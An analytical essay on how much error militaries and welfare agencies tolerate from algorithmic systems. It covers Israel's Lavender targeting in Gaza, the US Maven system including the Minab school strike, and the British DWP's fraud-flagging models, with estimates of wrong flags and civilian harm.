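The pressure came from the top of government. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cites an Israeli newspaper's account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, where the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why there weren't 5,000. The army had not approved that many. Ben Daniel is a fierce critic of the war, and his article does not show that anyone lowered Lavender's threshold because of this exchange. But if the officers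 are right, the army was working to a quota, flagging as many people as it could bomb.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that human involvement probably matters most when this threshold is set, because a low threshold could make a campaign effectively indiscriminate. Under the cost rule, attacking someone with a 90% chance of being a militant is justified only if wrongly killing a civilian is at most nine times as bad as leaving a militant alone. At 70%, the limit falls to 2.3 times. None of the officers described anyone discussing such a ratio, though one defended the practice in similar terms, saying that junior militants were not worth the time it took to check them, so the army had to accept the software's margin of error.

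B. made a better argument when he said he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. The fair comparison is with human analysts, who might well have been wrong more than 10% of the time when angry and exhausted. But the officers gave no error rate for human analysts. The nearest evidence is an internal audit, reported by The Washington Post, which found that a different tool, used to process language, was less accurate than a human officer would have been.

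### Twenty seconds per name

B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each person, just long enough to confirm that the target was male. The military wings had no women, so a female target meant the software had made a mistake. This check could not detect when the software had wrongly selected a civilian man.

The Washington Post's sources describe more varied practice. Reviews took from three minutes to five hours. Before the war, the army required two pieces of intelligence from human sources to support a prediction by Lavender. It cut this to one when the war began, and some soldiers in the Gaza division attacked without any such intelligence. One person thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, but said "they sometimes cut all the work".

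The law requires an army to do everything feasible to verify a target, so it matters whether there was time to do more. Reviewing 37,000 names takes about 206 hours of work at 20 seconds each, and 37,000 hours at an hour each. The Washington Post reports that about 300 soldiers staffed the target centre around the clock. If they had done nothing else, they could have given every name an hour by working a little over ten 12-hour shifts each. They also had the Gospel's targets to review, and an hour may not be enough to establish who someone is. Still, it seems the army could have checked far more carefully if it had been willing to bomb more slowly.

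### The civilian casualty limits

The army had separate limits on how many bystanders a strike could be expected to kill. Two of +972 Magazine's sources put the limit for a junior militant at 15 or 20 civilians in the first weeks. B. said officers barely considered bystanders at first. The limit later dropped to five, B. said, which made it hard to bomb a man whose whole family was at home, and then it rose again. The army sometimes authorised more than 100 civilian deaths to kill one senior commander. One source said it accepted about 300 to kill Ayman Nofal, a brigade commander.

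A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), supports the main point with much broader evidence, including interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials. It found that at 1 p.m. on 7 October the military leadership issued an order allowing mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 civilians in each strike. Officers could previously risk up to five civilians, or in rare cases ten, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the investigation. A senior officer told the Times that the leadership had believed Israel's existence was at stake.

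For comparison, an American general who helped run the air war against Islamic State said that the limit on civilian deaths in a strike on a low-level commander was typically zero. He needed special permission for a strike expected to kill 15 civilians.

A high casualty limit also means that more civilians can die from each misidentification. One officer gave the example of a house with one militant and ten civilians. Suppose the army bombs 100 houses, each with one targeted man and ten civilians inside, and 90 of the targeted men are militants. In the other ten houses, it kills 110 civilians, including the ten misidentified men, and no militants. If all 100 men had been alone, the same error rate would have led to ten civilian deaths.

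Estimates of the number of bystanders were also unreliable. A soldier told The Washington Post that his unit had assessed about 50 buildings by counting the mobile phones in a district and dividing by the number of people thought to live there. If the result was 25% or less, a building passed and went to a commander for a decision. The method missed children without phones and anyone whose battery was flat.

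The New York Times found that the Israeli military routinely failed to investigate after strikes, when it could have discovered such errors. The military therefore had little chance of learning whether the 90% figure still held.

### What the army says

In its published reply to the Guardian, which covered the same officers' testimony, the IDF (Israel Defense Forces) called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed militants whom the army could attack. It said it had no AI that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether a person is one, and that its directives require analysts to verify every target independently. It also denied approving bystander deaths by category, saying it assesses each strike individually.

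The IDF's denial about prediction is hard to believe. In his lecture, the head of Unit 8200's AI centre described software that detects "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and three people told The Washington Post that Lavender scores people in this way. In its other denials, the IDF mostly describes its rules, while the officers describe what they did. Elliott, a war crimes researcher, reconciles the two accounts by suggesting that the army built Lavender as an aid for analysts and then, under the pressure of the first weeks, used it to approve targets. He notes that the IDF did not explicitly deny the 20-second reviews.

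Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a reply to Elliott's article that unnamed sources may be biased or have little first-hand knowledge. The six sources for +972 Magazine are a small sample of an army, but The Washington Post spoke to more than a dozen people familiar with the systems and heard similar accounts of the scores and the shortened checks. The 90% test has weaker support because it depends on +972 Magazine's sources and the army has not published the results.

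The army has been more open about the casualty limits. The Forward reported that in December 2024 the army told The New York Times it had changed its rules of engagement after 7 October but had followed the law.

### Later evidence

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli database that listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead as of that May. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. The army disputed the figures. Even if they are correct, Lavender's error rate cannot be calculated from them, because most of the other dead may have been bystanders or fighters the army had not identified, and the 8,900 could include civilians the army mistook for fighters.

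The documentary *NAZA*, named after the army's acronym for collateral damage, added more testimony in September 2026. Its directors, Abraham and Szor, write in *‘NAZA’* (2026) that they interviewed 24 soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, and that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house. They conclude that the mass killing of civilians was intentional.

The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* argues that an army may estimate civilian deaths in order to reduce them, so the estimates do not prove an intention to kill. This is a fair objection to the film's conclusion about intent, but it does not address the error rate. Zlochin (2026), in *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, doubts that the witnesses had first-hand knowledge of the decisions they describe.

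The army similarly complains that the interviews mainly concern early intelligence work and reveal little about how it approves strikes, according to i24NEWS's *IDF disputes allegations in documentary NAZA as it becomes available to watch* (2026). The Guardian, which produced the film, answers that some of the soldiers gave final approval for strikes and that it checked their accounts against leaked classified documents. The army also says that AI has never selected targets autonomously. As of 7 December 2026, it had not said how often officers overrode the software's recommendations. If they rejected about one in ten, they might have caught most of the errors found in the sample. A rate near zero would support the officers who described themselves as a rubber stamp.

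Netanyahu has called for a comprehensive investigation of the people who took part in the film. South Africa has also questioned whether software made crucial decisions about what to bomb, in its genocide case against Israel at the International Court of Justice, the Washington Post reported. But genocide depends on intent, so the court could decide the case without establishing how often Lavender was wrong.

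## What is known about error limits in US military targeting?

The Maven software supported almost all American strikes in the 2026 war with Iran. As far as is publicly known, the Pentagon has never said what share of wrong targets it would accept from Maven, or how many real targets the software may miss. The Israeli officers who described Lavender gave an error rate, but there is no comparable figure for Maven. The public record consists of a few old accuracy figures and accounts of strikes that went wrong.

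### What Maven does

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, describes two main parts. Computer vision models search images and video from drones and satellites for objects such as vehicles. The Maven Smart System combines those detections with other intelligence on a single screen, which military staff use to rank targets and choose weapons. Palantir, which took on the work after Google left the project in 2018, makes this system. A human approves each strike, so Maven is a decision support system.

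Maven's main benefit is speed. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) quotes Vice Admiral Whitworth, who then ran the agency in charge of Maven's computer vision, as saying that Maven allowed 1,000 targeting decisions an hour. He also said that 20 people using it had outperformed the 2,000 who did the same work for the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If 20 people made 1,000 decisions in an hour, each person would have an average of 72 seconds per decision. But many of those decisions dismiss a target, so the ones that lead to a strike may get more time.

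### The accuracy figures

The best-known figure comes from a different tool, an experimental Air Force program for recognising missiles. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a 2021 news report, the Air Force first gave the program data from a sensor that viewed a single missile at a slant, then data from another sensor that viewed several missiles from almost directly above. Major General Daniel Simpson said the program was right perhaps 25% of the time but "was confident that it was right 90 percent of the time".

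That gap would make any threshold based on the score unreliable. Suppose an officer flags only objects that score above 0.9 because they consider a wrong flag nine times as bad as a miss. If only a quarter of those flags are right, the officer is in effect treating a wrong flag as a third as bad as a miss.

The main accuracy figures for Maven come from Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024. Air Force Times reports that Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Maven's first models were sometimes correct less than 10% of the time, according to a book by the journalist Katrina Manson.

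It is unclear what the 60% measures. If it is the share of real vehicles that Maven finds, the software misses 40 in 100, and the figure does not measure how often it mistakes a tractor for a tank. If it is the share of Maven's labels that are correct, 40 in 100 are wrong, compared with 16 in 100 for the analysts.

On the first reading, an army could reasonably prefer the less accurate method. Suppose an area contains 1,000 enemy vehicles. Maven searches all of it and finds 600. Analysts who have time to search only a tenth of the area find 84. But a wider search produces more wrong flags, which someone has to check.

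These figures date from 2024 and do not describe Maven as it is now. By 2026 the system also used Claude, a language model from Anthropic, and its vision models had probably changed. Journalists were still quoting the figures in March 2026, which suggests that the Pentagon had released nothing newer.

### A correct detection in Barisha

Maven's accuracy at recognising vehicles does not measure how often it leads to strikes on the wrong people. In October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near the Syrian village of Barisha. While most surveillance was focused on the compound, Maven detected a vehicle nearby that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack.

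Shabibi reports that Barakat, a farm labourer, was in the vehicle with two friends on the way home from an olive press. The attack killed both friends and blew off Barakat's right arm. The military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review. Maven's part in the attack became public only in 2026, through Manson's book.

This would count as a success in a test of object recognition, since Maven found a real vehicle that people had overlooked. If Barakat's account is right, the mistake was about who was in the vehicle. The detection made that mistake possible, because the commander might not otherwise have known the vehicle was there.

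### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven arrived in December 2017 at an airbase in Somalia where American special forces were stationed. Its models had first been trained on thousands of hours of drone footage of the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars.

In November 2026, Airwars and The Intercept published a comparison of alleged American strikes in Somalia in the two years before and the two years after Maven arrived there. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) gives the counts needed to calculate deaths per strike.

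| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. Of the 54 additional deaths, about 35 reflect more strikes and 19 reflect more deaths per strike. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from roughly nine of 64 to just over 30 of 153, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

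The comparison also cannot isolate the software's effect, because the rules for strikes changed in the same year. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". The administration loosened the near certainty standard that had applied to strikes there and let lower-ranking officers approve them. Either change could have produced more strikes and more civilian deaths without any new software. In March 2019, The Intercept (2019) reported that attacks had at least tripled under Trump and also linked mistakes to the looser rules.

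The two causes may have reinforced each other, since looser rules let commanders strike more of the targets that the software finds. The Intercept accepts that other factors contributed. The data support its narrower conclusion that there is no evidence Maven made strikes more accurate or reduced harm, but they do not show that Maven made strikes less accurate.

A better study would compare strikes that used Maven with strikes that did not, under the same rules, but the military may not have the records for such a comparison. In February 2024 an American strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, and the Pentagon later accepted responsibility for a civilian death. A senior official at Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, had said publicly that algorithms helped to identify the targets of that night's 85 strikes. When Airwars asked about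 al-Rawi's death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that anyone had used AI, then said the command had "no way of knowing" whether the strike was one of the 85. If that is true, the military cannot calculate an error rate for its AI-assisted strikes or tell whether they stay within a limit.

The civilian death counts are also disputed. The Intercept (2020) reported that, as of February 2020, Africa Command had admitted to only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, while Airwars thought the number of deaths could be as much as 6,800% higher. That would be nearly 140 deaths. *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that the command has published no assessments of civilian harm since 2025.

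### The Minab school

The United States and Israel began their air campaign against Iran on 28 February 2026. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify the most important targets and to help choose weapons. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Brian Hudson, an analyst writing in Foreign Policy In Focus, puts the total at 13,500 strikes, almost all supported by Maven. In March, the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding and extend its use across the military.

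On the first morning, American missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers died. Other counts are lower, but all exceed 150. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, reports that the school was less than 100 yards from an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. The building was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016.

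American databases still listed the site as military, although satellite images from 2018 showed a football pitch and playground markings. In 2019 an analyst noted that the building seemed to have become a school, but entered the remark in a tool that was not connected to the database planners use to build strike targets, according to press reports cited in a letter published by the Office of Senator Schiff (2026). The Decoder describes the main database as a 1980s system that depends heavily on manual entry and whose replacement is years late.

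If the school was the only wrong target among the first 1,000, then 0.1% of that day's targets were wrong. A military that accepted that error rate throughout the campaign would expect 13 or 14 wrong targets in 13,500 strikes. Because these might include schools as well as empty sheds, a limit on the number of errors would need a separate rule for the worst ones. Nobody outside the military can say whether the real share was near 0.1%, because no list of misidentified targets is public.

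### Was the software at fault?

Palantir and several commentators blame old data. In Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau, an American officer who works with AI, writes that flawed intelligence was the more likely cause, and that people validated the strike using satellite images and intelligence reviews. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also says the early speculation about AI was wrong. The site was classified before Maven existed, and planners working by hand from the same database could have made the same mistake.

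The software may still have made the mistake harder to catch. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review. The investigation found that overreliance on AI contributed to the strike, along with old intelligence and staff cuts, so the headline overstates AI's role. Maven cut some work on target lists from hours to minutes. Some at Central Command expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, which it did not do, so they may have relied on a check that nobody had built.

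Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". After the strike, however, it added a function to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. The addition shows that such a check was technically possible, though it does not prove that the earlier version was defective. In November 2026, TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* reported that the company was now emphasising civilian protection.

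CNN's sources, by contrast, said the Pentagon's target-development platform did contain warnings to re-verify old intelligence, and that people repeatedly ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The two accounts are compatible if the platform flagged records as old but Maven did not detect that this one was wrong. If CNN's sources are right, the main failure was a decision to proceed without checking. Whoever made it accepted a higher risk of error to save time, without any figure for how much higher.

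Even if the error came from stale data rather than the software, that does not excuse the military. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) argues that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions, which the law of war requires. The school had a public website with photographs of its pupils, so the military could have identified the building quickly. The United States also chose when to start bombing, so lack of time is a poor excuse for not checking targets it had listed for years.

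The official findings on the Iran school strike remain secret. A preliminary assessment in March found the United States at fault, and investigators submitted their report to Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the later delay was due to the need to examine failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, KEYT reported. The Associated Press (2026) found that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit, but that by early July the administration had neither directly accepted blame nor released any findings. Lawmakers demanded the report on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026). In September the Pentagon said the incident was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the report had been nearly complete for months.

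### Cuts to the offices that test and count

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 so that someone other than the officials who buy weapons would check whether the weapons work under realistic conditions. Such an office could test a system like Maven on unfamiliar terrain before commanders rely on it. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader, about half its previous staff.

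The Pentagon also had an office, created by Congress, that worked to prevent civilian deaths and learn from those that happened. Michigan Public (2026) reported that Hegseth scaled it back dramatically. By Erfan's account of the Bloomberg investigation, Hegseth cut civilian harm staff across the department by about 90%, to fewer than 20 people. The team at Central Command went from ten people to one, and no civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

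A full team might not have caught the error on the day. Ten people splitting 1,000 targets and spending ten minutes on each would have needed nearly 17 hours. The team would have been more useful earlier, in the years when satellite images showed the school but the database had not changed.

Some reporting to Congress continues because the law requires it. A Pentagon report made public in August 2026 acknowledged that two US strikes in Yemen in 2025 killed more than 140 civilians, according to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026). This admission was much franker than Africa Command's about Somalia, but it came more than a year after the strikes, too late to change how the military chose targets in that campaign or in the opening of the Iran war.

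### Should grave harm stop the software?

Hudson proposes a "civilian stop rule", under which credible evidence of grave civilian harm would temporarily suspend the AI system's use in comparable missions. An independent review of the data and the approval process would follow, along with a public explanation of the system's role. The rule would apply even if the harm was not a crime, and it would not ban military AI.

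He takes the idea from software engineering, where an "error budget" is an agreed amount of failure. When a service exceeds it, engineers stop releasing new versions until they have fixed the problem. Unlike an error budget, his rule sets no number, so a single grave incident would be enough to trigger it. It would also stop the system's use, whereas an exhausted error budget stops only new releases. A closer military equivalent would have been to delay Maven's permanent status until the Minab inquiry had finished. That would have been far less disruptive in wartime, and it would still have given the Pentagon a reason to finish the inquiry.

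Maven supported nearly all the strikes in Iran, so a full suspension would have slowed or halted the campaign in its first week. Supporters of the rule might welcome that. A commander would answer that troops may die while targets go unstruck, and that planners working in haste without the software may make more mistakes than they did with it. The extent of the disruption would depend largely on how the rule defined "comparable". If it meant only strikes based on intelligence that nobody had verified for several years, the rule would remove the most doubtful targets and leave the rest.

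The rule could also discourage the military from admitting harm, since an admission would trigger the suspension. If the military alone judged which reports of harm were credible, the rule might fail, as the official count of two civilian casualties in Somalia suggests. An outside body would have to judge the reports, and it would need records of which strikes had used AI.

Fecteau makes the main argument for leaving matters as they are, though not in direct reply to Hudson. Army doctrine makes commanders the final authority for targeting and for "acceptable levels of risk". AI can organise information, but lawyers review strikes, commanders approve them, and people remain responsible for the outcome. On this view, US commanders already set the error tolerance, and a halt imposed from outside would take that decision away from the officer who answers for it.

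This is a reasonable answer to the claim that machines now choose whom to kill, but it answers Hudson less well, because his complaint concerns errors across thousands of strikes. A commander who approves one target cannot tell from that target's file how often Maven's other recommendations were wrong. Fecteau himself worries that people will increasingly validate the software's logic instead of challenging it. Witnesses at a congressional hearing in September similarly warned that human approval may not be enough (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

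Congress has considered a milder measure in a House defence bill for 2027, which would extend the Pentagon's AI policy to software that supports planning, target development and recommendations to attack. Hudson notes that the bill would not automatically pause a system after a disaster.

### A dial for the commander's risk

*Expediting the Targeting Process Responsibly using Artificial Intelligence* (Lowrance, Harris and Pfaff, US Army War College, about 2022) proposes a way for commanders to set the acceptable risk. The design is for a large war with thousands of targets a day, in which analysts could not check every detection before it was out of date. The commander turns a dial to the level of risk they accept. A controller combines that setting with the software's confidence in each target and determines how many steps a human must check.

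Risk tolerance and confidence each run from 0 to 100, and a value can fall partly into two categories. A risk tolerance of 33 counts as half low and half moderate, while a confidence of 66 counts as half moderate and half high. That gives four combinations, each with a weight of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each combination has a level of human involvement, which is 0 for minimum, 0.5 for moderate or 1 for maximum. The controller averages the four levels. A result below 0.25 means minimum oversight, and one above 0.75 means maximum.

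Suppose the rules assign these levels:

| Software's confidence | Low risk tolerance | Moderate risk tolerance | High risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| High | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

With the dial at 33, the average is 0.25 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0) = 0.5, so the target gets moderate oversight. If the commander turns the dial to 66, the average falls to 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125, and the same target gets minimum oversight. The software then handles every step until a targeting officer reviews the result and decides whether to fire, a decision that a human always makes.

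The design has an advantage over what is known of current practice, because the commander's tolerance becomes a setting that the system could log and an investigator could later read. The commander can also adjust the setting to the circumstances. Lowrance and colleagues expect a commander to choose a low setting in a crowded city and a high one when the enemy is about to overrun friendly troops in open country.

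Lowrance and colleagues chose the dial because commanders would find it hard to relate their tolerance for risk to a confidence threshold. But the dial has no unit, so a commander who turns it from 33 to 66 still does not know whether that means one more wrong target in 1,000 or one more in ten. They also describe missing a target as "even worse" than a false positive. That may be right for tanks in open country, but the commander might weigh the two errors differently.

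The controller also depends on the software's confidence being accurate. The Air Force program's confidence was 90% when its accuracy was about 25%, so the controller would have let many of its mistakes through with little review. Lowrance and colleagues recognise that classifiers fail on unfamiliar data, and they recommend regular spot checks and retraining. They had not yet tested the design. For a later version, they suggest training an AI to choose the level of oversight, with a penalty each time a human had to correct the outcome. If hurried reviewers corrected very little, that training would steadily reduce review.

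## How do benefits agencies decide how many wrong flags to tolerate?

A benefits agency usually decides how many claims its staff can review, and the number of wrong flags depends on that decision. A model trained on past investigations scores every current claim, and staff review the highest-scoring claims first, so the cutoff score depends on how many claims they can review.

Suppose an agency pays 10,000 claims, of which 500 are incorrect, and its model ranks them fairly well.

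| Claims staff can review | Incorrect claims found | Correct claims reviewed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 500 | 175 | 325 | 65% |
| 1,000 | 260 | 740 | 74% |
| 2,000 | 360 | 1,640 | 82% |

If the agency hires enough staff to go from 1,000 reviews to 2,000, it finds another 100 incorrect claims and reviews another 900 people whose claims are correct. Under the cost rule, the extra reviews are worthwhile only if missing an incorrect claim is at least nine times as bad as reviewing a correct one. An agency that counts only money might well decide that it is, since a review takes about a day of an official's time and an overpayment can continue for years.

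That sum leaves out the burden on claimants. In Britain, a flag can pause a payment until an official reviews the case. According to the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025), a claimant under a full review has two weeks to send evidence before a telephone interview, and their benefit can be suspended if they miss the deadline.

Some checks look into claimants' private lives to establish whether they live as a couple, because couples get less than two single people. At the Public Accounts Committee hearing transcribed in *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025), Neil Couling, the official in charge of tackling benefit fraud, recalled that officials once looked for shared salt and pepper pots. Disability News Service's *DWP destroyed my life, says disabled woman repeatedly forced through universal credit* (2026) reports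 one woman's account of repeated reviews by a department that knew of her history of suicidal thoughts.

### The British advances model

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for people of working age. New claimants wait about five weeks for their first payment and can ask for an advance to cover bills until then. When the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) let people apply for advances online, fraudsters took advantage. Auditors counted about 100,000 suspected fraudulent claims in 18 months, worth between £98 million and £147 million, as Trendall (2026) recounts in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*

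One of the department's responses was a machine learning model, trained on the outcomes of past requests, that estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent. If the score is above a threshold, payment stops until a caseworker decides whether to approve the request. Caseworkers don't see the score or whether the model referred the request, and they also receive some low-scoring requests as a control.

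The threshold is not public. *Universal Credit Advances Model*, DWP's entry in the government's algorithm register, names the head of the department's Integrated Risk and Intelligence Service as the responsible official. It omits how often the department uses the model, how the model is built and what data trained it, on the grounds that these details could help fraudsters. That is a reasonable argument for hiding the characteristics that raise a score, but a weaker one for hiding the total number of flags, from which a fraudster would learn very little.

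The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment for 2024–25, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), counts a flag as correct if a caseworker refuses the advance. If a caseworker refuses an honest claimant who can't produce a document, the flag still counts as a fraud found. The department also feeds review outcomes back into the model, so the model may learn to flag similar people.

### How many of the flags were right?

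The assessment reports that caseworkers confirmed fraud 2.9 times as often among the model's flags as in a comparison sample, but not what share of the flags proved right. The department built the sample by combining random selections of high-risk and low-risk requests "in equal proportions". If half the sample had been high-risk requests and nobody had adjusted for this, the ratio could not have exceeded two. The sample must therefore have represented all requests in some way, so the model's flags were right about 2.9 times as often as flags chosen at random.

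Most flags would be right only if more than 17% of all requests were fraudulent, since 2.9 × 17% is about 50%. This is unlikely. The department estimates that fraud and error cost between nothing and £60 million of the £800 million it paid in advances that year, or at most 7.5%. Other checks stop some fraudulent requests before payment, so the rate is probably higher among requests than among payments, but it would have to be more than twice as high for most flags to be right.

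The same method gives an estimate of the number of wrong flags. The department's top official, Sir Peter Schofield, told MPs that caseworkers had refused about 7,000 of the model's flags in three years, or about 2,300 a year. The table shows how many flags the model must have produced in an average year at different rates of fraud, assuming the 2.9 ratio held throughout.

| Share of all requests that are fraudulent | Share of flags that are right | Wrong flags a year |
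|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 78,000 |
| 3% | 9% | 24,000 |
| 7.5% | 22% | 8,400 |

The department could replace this table with one line giving the share of flags that proved right. Schofield wrote that the department had no "formal random enquiry programme" to measure the share of requests that are fraudulent, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). But calculating a ratio of 2.9 requires dividing one percentage by another, and one of the two is the share of flags that proved right.

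The model may be defensible even if most of its flags are wrong, because only a minority of claimants now face a check. Previously, all claimants had to attend a face-to-face appointment before they could get an advance. When the model flags a request and a caseworker approves it, the median delay is one day. However, the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and it excludes honest claimants whose requests a caseworker wrongly refused.

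The savings are also small. The National Audit Office puts them at £4.4 million over three years, and the department does not know what the model cost. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall that this raises questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Schofield told MPs that the model is a small experiment alongside more conventional checks, which have produced most of the reduction in advances fraud.

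### Savings targets

The advances model is far smaller than Targeted Case Review, a programme that checks existing Universal Credit claims. At the time of the 2025 audit, the programme did not use machine learning, and the department picked claims using simple rules, plus some at random. The programme shows what happens to wrong flags when an agency sets a savings target.

In December 2021 the department expected the reviews to save £2 billion by 2026–27. By late 2025 the target was to save £13.6 billion by March 2030. The number of reviewers grew accordingly, and an outside contractor employed about 2,600 of them. The last column of the table shows the National Audit Office's average rates applied to the number of reviews.

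| Year | Reviewers | Reviews | Expected share incorrect | Actual share incorrect | Reviews that found nothing wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 (from August) | 946 | 25,000 | 34% | 32% | 17,000 |
| 2023–24 | 3,039 | 202,000 | 25% | 24% | 154,000 |
| 2024–25 | 6,061 | 924,000 | 24% | 20% | 739,000 |

The expected share is the closest the department has come to stating an error tolerance for these reviews. It expected 24% of reviews in 2024–25 to find an incorrect claim, which meant accepting that 76% would not. The actual figure was 80%, so the programme exceeded that tolerance. But the programme had saved £581 million by March 2025, 11% more than expected, and savings are its main measure of success. The government paid for another year of reviews and extended them to Pension Credit, a benefit for older people.

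One would expect the success rate to fall as a team works further down a list, but the fall could have other causes. Couling told MPs that the programme had started with a partial method, and that the full one was finding errors in about 28% of cases. The targeted reviews can look worse than chance because the department's annual random sample, which finds errors in 24% of claims, counts errors as small as 10p, while the reviews look for large ones. By the department's own analysis, targeting raises the share of claims in which errors are found by about 12 percentage points.

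HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes*, the government's reply to the committee, sets out plans for 5,930 reviewers. At the 2024–25 pace of 1.07 reviews per person per day, they would complete about 1.4 million reviews a year, assuming 220 working days. Even at a success rate of 28%, about a million of those reviews would find nothing wrong.

The department also has a public goal for the errors it misses, which is to cut overpayments to 2.8% of benefit spending by 2028–29. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026) gives the latest rate as 3.2% overall and 8.5% for Universal Credit. MPs asked for a stricter goal, but the government refused to set one before agreeing with the auditors on what cost-effective control would look like. Neither the goal nor the savings target limits how many correct claims officials may review.

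Couling pointed out that the department has its own reason to avoid wrong flags, since "it burns money to look at the cases". But this only discourages reviews that cost more than they save. If a review costs the department £300 and finding a typical incorrect claim saves £3,000, reviews pay for themselves even when nine in ten find nothing.

Machine learning may soon choose these cases too. In November, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing a model to select them, with staff still making every decision. A month earlier, an MP had asked how many AI referrals for investigation proved correct, and for which groups. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that no model refers claims "directly for fraud investigation". The answer gave no figures on referrals, although the advances model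 refers requests to caseworkers every day.

### Which groups did the model flag more?

The department first analysed the advances model's fairness in February 2024 and kept the results private until the Public Law Project obtained them under freedom of information law. The results showed statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, according to Computer Weekly's *DWP 'fairness analysis' reveals bias in AI fraud detection system*. The department published its next analysis in July 2025, after repeated pressure from the Public Accounts Committee.

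In the table, a value of 1 means that a group fared the same as the group it is compared with.

| Group | Compared with | Likelihood of a flag | Likelihood that a flag was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single people | 0.83 | 0.24 |
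| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

People aged 66 and over were 49 times as likely to be flagged as those aged 35 to 44, though they made up only 0.1% of the cases. Couling said pensioners can usually get Universal Credit only if they have a younger partner, so the model treats their requests as unusual. When Sarah Olney, an MP on the committee, objected that the problem began at 45, he replied that pensioners' partners can be much younger. The assessment gives his explanation little support, since the model flagged couples less often than single people.

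The department compares each group with other people on two ratios: how often its members are flagged and how often those flags are right. It calls a result good if both ratios are above 1 or both are below 1. This is an odd test, because a model that works equally well for everyone can fail it. If fraud is more common in one group, such a model will flag that group more often, and its flags will be right just as often as other people's. The first ratio will be above 1 and the second will be 1. For non-UK nationals, the second ratio is close to 1, and the department called the result inconsistent and promised to retrain the model. Yet it rates the results for couples as good because both ratios are below 1, although a flag on a couple was only a quarter as likely to be right as a flag on a single person.

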